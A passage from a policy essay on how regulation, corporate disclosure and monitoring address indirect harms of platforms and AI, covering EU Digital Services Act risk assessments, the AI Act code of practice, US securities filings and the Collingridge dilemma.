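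On paper, this covers indirect harm well. If the Act had applied in 2018, Facebook would have had to assess the foreseeable effects of its new ranking on elections, including political parties' response, before launching it. Under the Act's preamble, companies should also test their assumptions with the groups most affected, which is close to second-order red teaming.

### What the companies wrote

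TikTok, Amazon, Meta and others published their first assessments in late 2024 (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign and research organisations, reviewed them in March 2025. It found that companies focused on harmful posts by users and wrote little about risks from the design of their own products. The companies also gave few figures that would let outsiders judge whether safeguards worked.

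The companies' severity ratings are hard to compare. Watolla (2026) found in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that Snapchat used a three-point scale, Pinterest a four-point scale, TikTok a five-point scale, and Google no scale. X attributed much of the risk to "bad actors" who "may stay a step ahead". A company that looks only for such misuse will overlook publishers and parties who follow its rules but tailor what they write to its ranking system.

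TikTok's 2025 assessment considered design but included little useful measurement. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, reports that TikTok recognised that a long run of similar videos can harm a viewer even if each video is within its rules. But it gave a single rating to a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and excessive use, rating it medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard breaks up runs of videos that are within the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether that safeguard works.

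According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), an internal review described a control group of about 10% of users for whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. TikTok could probably have measured how much the changes helped by comparing that group with other users.

Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but considered generative AI in relation to every kind of harm in their 2026 assessments. Google, for example, added risks from people turning to AI when thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. This is an improvement, but Google did not add these risks through foresight, because in October 2024 a mother had already sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over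 her son's suicide.

### What the regulators made of it

The Act requires the Board to work with the Commission to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best ways to reduce them. The first appeared in November 2025 and the second in July 2026. Both list what companies say they do without calling any of it good practice, and the Board says that nothing in the second report should count as guidance on complying with the Act.

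Watolla argues that the first report neglected foreseeable harms because it covered only harms that had already occurred. As evidence, Watolla cites the Board's statement that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", but this seems to mean the opposite. The same sentence appears in the second report, just after the Board distinguishes a risk of harm from actual harm, and there it means that the Board lists risks without claiming that the harm has happened.

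Watolla's other criticisms are stronger. The first report did not show which risks were most common or how they varied between countries, and it did not examine whether companies' measures worked. Many of the risks in the second report, such as fake reviews and compulsive scrolling, are also well known, so it provides few early warnings.

The Board replies, in effect, that the system is young, and it expects later reports to identify best practices and draw on research using data that platforms must now share. The Commission was fairly positive at first, and in November 2025 it considered the platforms' management of risks generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*.

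### Penalties for poor assessments

Six months later, the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million, its first penalty for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. It had also failed to properly assess how its recommender system and payments to influencers could spread illegal goods. Testers working for the Commission found that a very high percentage of the chargers they bought on Temu failed basic safety tests.

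Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision reflected its first assessment, not its current systems, according to Azernews' *European Commission fines Temu €200 million*. Temu didn't need official guidance to test some of its own chargers, though companies had little guidance when they wrote their first assessments. In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for similar failings. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reports that AliExpress also called its fine disproportionate and said it invested substantial resources in assessing risks.

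Two other cases are still at a preliminary stage, and the companies can contest the findings. In November 2026 the Commission alleged that TikTok had identified some of the risks of repetitive feeds but had not analysed them properly. The Commission's investigators had examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. In December it accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam adverts. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified this risk, and it remained largely unchanged through the company's first four yearly assessments.

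None of these four cases concerns a chain of adaptation. Unsafe goods and scams are misuse, and a repetitive feed harms the viewer directly.

The duty to assess a feature before launch has produced the quickest result. In April 2024 TikTok released an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, including the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and agreed in August to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The case changed a product and not only a document, though nobody knows how much harm the rewards would have done.

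### The most capable AI models

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks. They can follow a code of practice or show in some other way that they comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

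The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out two ways of identifying risks, and developers who sign it must use both. In the first, the developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decides which of them are systemic. In the second, it takes four risks that the code has already chosen:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,
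2. loss of human control over AI,
3. cyberattacks, and
4. harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur and uses them in estimating its likelihood and severity. Unlike the futures in scenario planning, each scenario describes a route to a harm that is already on the list.

The code's examples for the first approach include indirect social effects, such as risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentrated power. A developer must consider these risks but may conclude that none of them is systemic. The definition of systemic risk also excludes much of the harm from cheap, ordinary use, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. A model far below the threshold can write a job application, so a flood of applications is hardly specific to those models.

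These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

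The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Because the Commission has so few staff, it will probably prioritize urgent incidents over slow social effects.

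The Digital Services Act may be better suited to addressing some effects of AI. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. OpenAI must therefore assess ChatGPT's foreseeable effects on fundamental rights, which include media pluralism. A careful assessment would have to consider what happens to news sites when readers get their answers from a chatbot.

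### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues studied what companies disclose in US filings when the law requires them to report only risks to investors. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. AI models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. In half of these cases, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk by its next regular filing. A company first disclosed it after the incident in only 5% of cases.

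Companies have become much more open about some harms, but hardly more open about "social system harms", such as damage to the supply of news.

| Kind of harm | Share never disclosed, earlier | Share never disclosed, recently |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting social groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

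Differences in the kinds of harm companies cause don't explain the gap. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the relevant risk before 66% of its system failures but before none of its social system harms. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, companies appeared to have disclosed the relevant risk before 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the actual data.

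The likely explanation is cost. A company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A faulty car leads to recalls and lawsuits, and people can often claim compensation when a company violates their privacy. Harm to the public at large rarely gives anyone such a claim. However, the researchers could observe only disclosures, not costs, so they can't rule out that some companies faced a real financial risk and left it out.

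The matching is lenient toward companies, since almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about a company's AI. The 67% figure for system failures is therefore a poor measure of how specific the warnings were. The sample also leaves out companies that did not file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok.

A more basic limitation is that the databases record events with a date and a headline, such as a chatbot's threat to a student. The study therefore probably misses most indirect harm, such as the slow disappearance of unusual candidates from job interviews. It also can't show what companies foresaw, because staff may expect a harm that the company's lawyers see no need to mention.

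### Foresight or paperwork?

These duties have produced a lot of paperwork, but so far it has done little to help anyone anticipate indirect harm. It can still help regulators check what companies report. For example, because Temu had to put its estimate of illegal goods in writing, the Commission could check the estimate by buying goods from the site.

Earlier experience in the United States suggests that such checks matter. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Disclosure of cybersecurity risks worked less well. Unlike a mine's injury count, a warning that hackers might attack is true of any company. After the regulator issued guidance in 2011, companies began to mention these risks regardless of how exposed they were, and their warnings became less useful for predicting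 which companies would suffer a breach.

The coverage of the duties is also uneven, as the hiring example shows.

| Duty | Would it cover the hiring example? |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Possibly, for a large platform such as LinkedIn, if the harm affects fundamental rights |
| AI Act, most capable models | Probably not, because weaker models can write applications too |
| AI Act, "high-risk" systems | Partly. Makers of screening software must look for foreseeable risks, but fair software would pass however many applications arrived |
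| US securities law | Only if the harm could matter to investors |

The EU has postponed the start of the third of these duties to December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

Companies can reason about how people will adapt to a safeguard when doing so serves their interests. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But the argument has some support. In 2025 David Lang and colleagues found that after American states required age checks, searches for the largest compliant site fell by about half, while searches for the largest non-compliant site rose by almost half.

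The Commission could ask for forecasts like Pornhub's in a form it can check. Before a major change to its ranking, a platform would name the groups likely to adapt and predict at least one measurable response, such as the share of parties' posts that attack opponents. A year later it would publish the actual figure beside the prediction.

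## Foresight compared with monitoring and correction

A platform would combine foresight with monitoring if it published a forecast and, a year later, the actual figure. Some scholars favor relying mostly on monitoring. The best known, David Collingridge, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can rarely predict a technology's harms in time to prevent them, and should instead make mistakes easy to correct.

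### Testing the Collingridge dilemma

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the Collingridge dilemma as a formal argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. A technology is at either an early or a late stage of development.
2. At an early stage, people don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it.
3. At a late stage they can see the effects, but so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.
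4. Attempts to control the technology therefore fail either way.

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, those changes had become difficult.

The second premise is too strong as a general rule. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) compared the dilemma with forty years of managing environmental and safety risks and found that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new industrial process still burns fuel and leaves waste, for example, and chemists may already know what the waste does. Likewise, Virginia's researchers could estimate data centres' effect on household bills because they understood the electricity market, even though chatbots were new.

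But Parson thinks knowledge is much weaker when the harm depends on how people respond. Even a simple response can make a forecast wrong. For example, people drive more when their cars use less fuel, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. He expects the most trouble from products with many possible uses, such as smartphones. The second premise therefore fits indirect harm better than it fits pollution, although Bainbridge's warning about lost skills shows that it has exceptions.

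The third premise is weaker for software than for highways. Facebook could stop counting angry reactions without rebuilding anything, and TikTok suspended its rewards for watching videos within days. But changing the software doesn't always reverse people's responses to it. X users who switched off the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found through it, and their opinions did not measurably change.

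Parson also describes cases in which strong control made up for poor knowledge. Nuclear plants, for example, are few and have expert operators, who could add several layers of protection without knowing exactly what would go wrong. Hiring, by contrast, is done by a great many employers who each make their own decisions, with no comparable expert operators.

### Making mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge called a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little lasting damage. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite his dilemma but neglect much of his advice about escaping it. Collingridge distrusted projects that take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure, as a power plant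 built for data centres does.

An employer buying screening software could follow his advice by signing a one-year contract instead of a five-year one. It could keep some recruiters who can judge applications without the software, in case it fails. It could also start with one department, so that it doesn't come to depend on the software before anyone knows how well it works.

Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume that demand will grow and build more power plants. Customers then adjust to the plentiful supply by using more energy, so the forecast sets off the change that seems to confirm it. Customers of the grid operator PJM already pay for the expected demand of unbuilt data centres, and new power plants would give PJM a reason to welcome more data centres.

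Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much is worth paying for. The mistakes might turn out to be trivial, or the goal might be so urgent that a less flexible approach is worth the risk. Competition makes this harder, since an employer that keeps spare recruiters has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Croy recommends that at least some of the options under development be easy to correct, which seems more realistic than requiring every technology to be.

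### Resilience and late lessons

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further than Collingridge in defending trial and error. He contrasted anticipation (preventing dangers before they do damage) with resilience (coping with them afterwards and learning from them). He thought resilience was usually better because people cannot predict most dangers and taking risks produces the wealth and knowledge that make societies safer. Banning a new drug, for instance, prevents its side effects but also any cures.

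Wildavsky did accept that societies should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

A society can recover, however, while some of its members do not. The American economy adapted well to the car, but the poverty rate among households without one was higher in 2014 than in 1960. Indirect harm often falls on people who gain little from a technology, so the wealth that technology creates may not help them cope.

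The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) makes the opposing case. It examines when the first credible warnings about hazards such as asbestos came and what officials did about them. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers and that its particles were jagged like glass. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had said nine of his fellow workers had died. According to the agency, nobody checked this claim or investigated the surviving workers, although Deane had suggested what statistics on deaths would help. More evidence followed from workers in 1910 and from experiments on rats in 1911.

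Britain introduced dust controls for some asbestos work in 1931 but decided to ban white asbestos only in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report. The EU followed in 1999. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle* cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders.

The asbestos case supports acting on evidence more than it supports predicting harm, because Deane was describing injuries that had already happened and the harm was direct. It is still a problem for Wildavsky's argument, because resilience depends on people learning from their mistakes, and officials took decades to learn from this one. Disease can also appear decades after someone breathes in the dust, so even an immediate ban would have come too late for many workers.

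The agency chose cases in which it already knew the warnings had been right. It concedes that nobody could have foreseen some of the harms, but finds that in many cases officials ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. A second volume in 2013 examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be real false alarms. That result is reassuring about the precautions governments took, but the count excludes mistaken warnings that they rightly ignored.

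### Adapting to AI

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems developers build, and who can use them, will become harder as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They therefore want societies also to reduce the harm a given AI capability does once in use, much as towns build flood defences while governments try to cut emissions.

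They describe three ways to do this: avoiding a harmful use, defending against the first harm it causes, and remedying the damage that follows. In the hiring example, a job board could avoid the flood by capping applications per person. Employers could defend against its effects by checking some of the applications their software rejects. A labour ministry could remedy the damage by helping people with unusual careers find work.

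Bernardi and colleagues propose a repeating cycle in which people identify and forecast risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. The cycle begins with foresight, so it doesn't replace prediction. They also warn that some harms may become permanent if nobody acts in time. Large job losses, for example, could cause social instability that would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

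The framework has a weakness in dealing with indirect harm because it treats adaptation mainly as a remedy. In the hiring example, adaptation also causes the harm, since an employer who buys screening software is adapting sensibly to AI. Public remedies can also start new chains of effects, as the rule requiring human checks did in one of the hiring scenarios.

### What monitoring can catch

Much of the monitoring this cycle needs already exists. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published reports that sort conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists reported that about 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work.

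Other researchers track AI's effect on jobs. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They estimated that employment in this group had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers. Two months later Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force.

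Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's, rely heavily on press reports. They mostly miss gradual harms, as the study of securities filings did.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for more of this work in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They think research on AI's effects on society gets far too little emphasis, and this year they made societal resilience a separate priority. They want trials of AI's effects on mental health that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. They also want researchers to consider the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI, which is essential for finding indirect harm.

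Public discussion can also provide early signs of harm. A 2026 study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. Because the study looked back at old posts, it doesn't show that someone watching at the time would have noticed the increase.

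| Source | Could catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' usage data | The start of a chain, such as applicants taking up chatbots | Websites losing visitors because chatbots answer the questions |
| Labour statistics | Fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations | Employers hiring as many people as before but rejecting unusual candidates |
| Incident databases | A lawsuit over automatic rejection | Slow changes, such as phones becoming unaffordable |
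| Public posts | New problems that users describe in their own words | People who are offline or don't know why they were harmed |
| Gradual trials | Effects on the people taking part | Publishers or employers who adapt only once nearly everyone uses the product |

The sources are more useful in combination. If usage data showed more people writing job applications with chatbots, a labour ministry could start asking employers how many applications they receive. The US government's monthly survey of employers counts vacancies, hires and departures, but not applications. LinkedIn has application counts for its own site, and the *New York Times* reported in June 2025 that applications there had risen by more than 45% in a year.

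### When waiting is too expensive

A simple calculation helps in deciding whether to act early or wait for evidence. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody acts early, L its cost per year, T the number of years before people notice and correct it, and R the cost of any damage that remains. The expected cost of waiting is then

p × (L × T + R).

Early action that would prevent all the harm is worthwhile if it costs less than this. The costs in the table are invented, and the probability of 0.24 comes from the earlier example of a four-link chain.

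| Kind of harm | L | T | R | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, soon noticed and reversible | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Fast | 50 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| Hard to notice or correct | 10 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Hard to reverse | 10 | 2 | 100 | 28.8 |

If early action costs 10, waiting is better only in the first row. In the other three rows, acting early is worthwhile even though the harm will probably never happen. Foresight is therefore most useful when a harm is fast or hard to reverse, and monitoring is most useful when it is slow, measurable and reversible.

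Monitoring can shorten the time it takes to notice a harm, but not necessarily the time it takes to act. Publishers complained about Facebook's new ranking within months, yet Facebook went on counting angry reactions until September 2020. Monitoring also can't do much about damage that remains after a correction, so waiting for a slow harm to appear is safe only if people can still reverse it when they notice it. The suburbs grew slowly enough for officials to watch, but moving homes and shops back would have been enormously expensive.

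Croy would object that estimating these quantities requires the foresight that Collingridge thought impossible. That is true of the probability and the yearly cost, but people can often judge how reversible a decision is by looking at the technology, as Collingridge argued. An official in 1944 might not have foreseen the decline of city centres, but could have known that a highway would be harder to remove than a bus route.

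### Choosing what to measure

Monitoring requires deciding what to measure, and a poor choice can hide a harm. Bernardi and colleagues give the fall in pedestrian collisions in Britain as an example of a society adapting to a risk. But in *One False Move* (1990), Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg found that the share of English seven- and eight-year-olds who went to school without an adult had fallen from 80% in 1971 to 9% in 1990. Parents had responded to traffic by keeping children off the streets. Anyone who counted only accidents would have concluded that the roads had become safer and missed the children's loss of independence.

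Measurement also has to begin before people adapt, or later figures will have no baseline. A ministry that starts counting applications per vacancy after the number has tripled may take the higher number for normal. Scenario planners can help by naming signposts in advance, and a red team can suggest which groups to watch. They don't need to predict the size of the harm, because the measurements will show how large it is.

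In the red-team example, nobody read the 200 applications that the employer's software rejected. A recruiter could read ten of them, chosen at random, in about an hour. If good candidates with unusual careers kept turning up, the employer would know that the software was rejecting people the employer wanted to hire. But the employer would make this check only if somebody already suspected that the software might reject such people.
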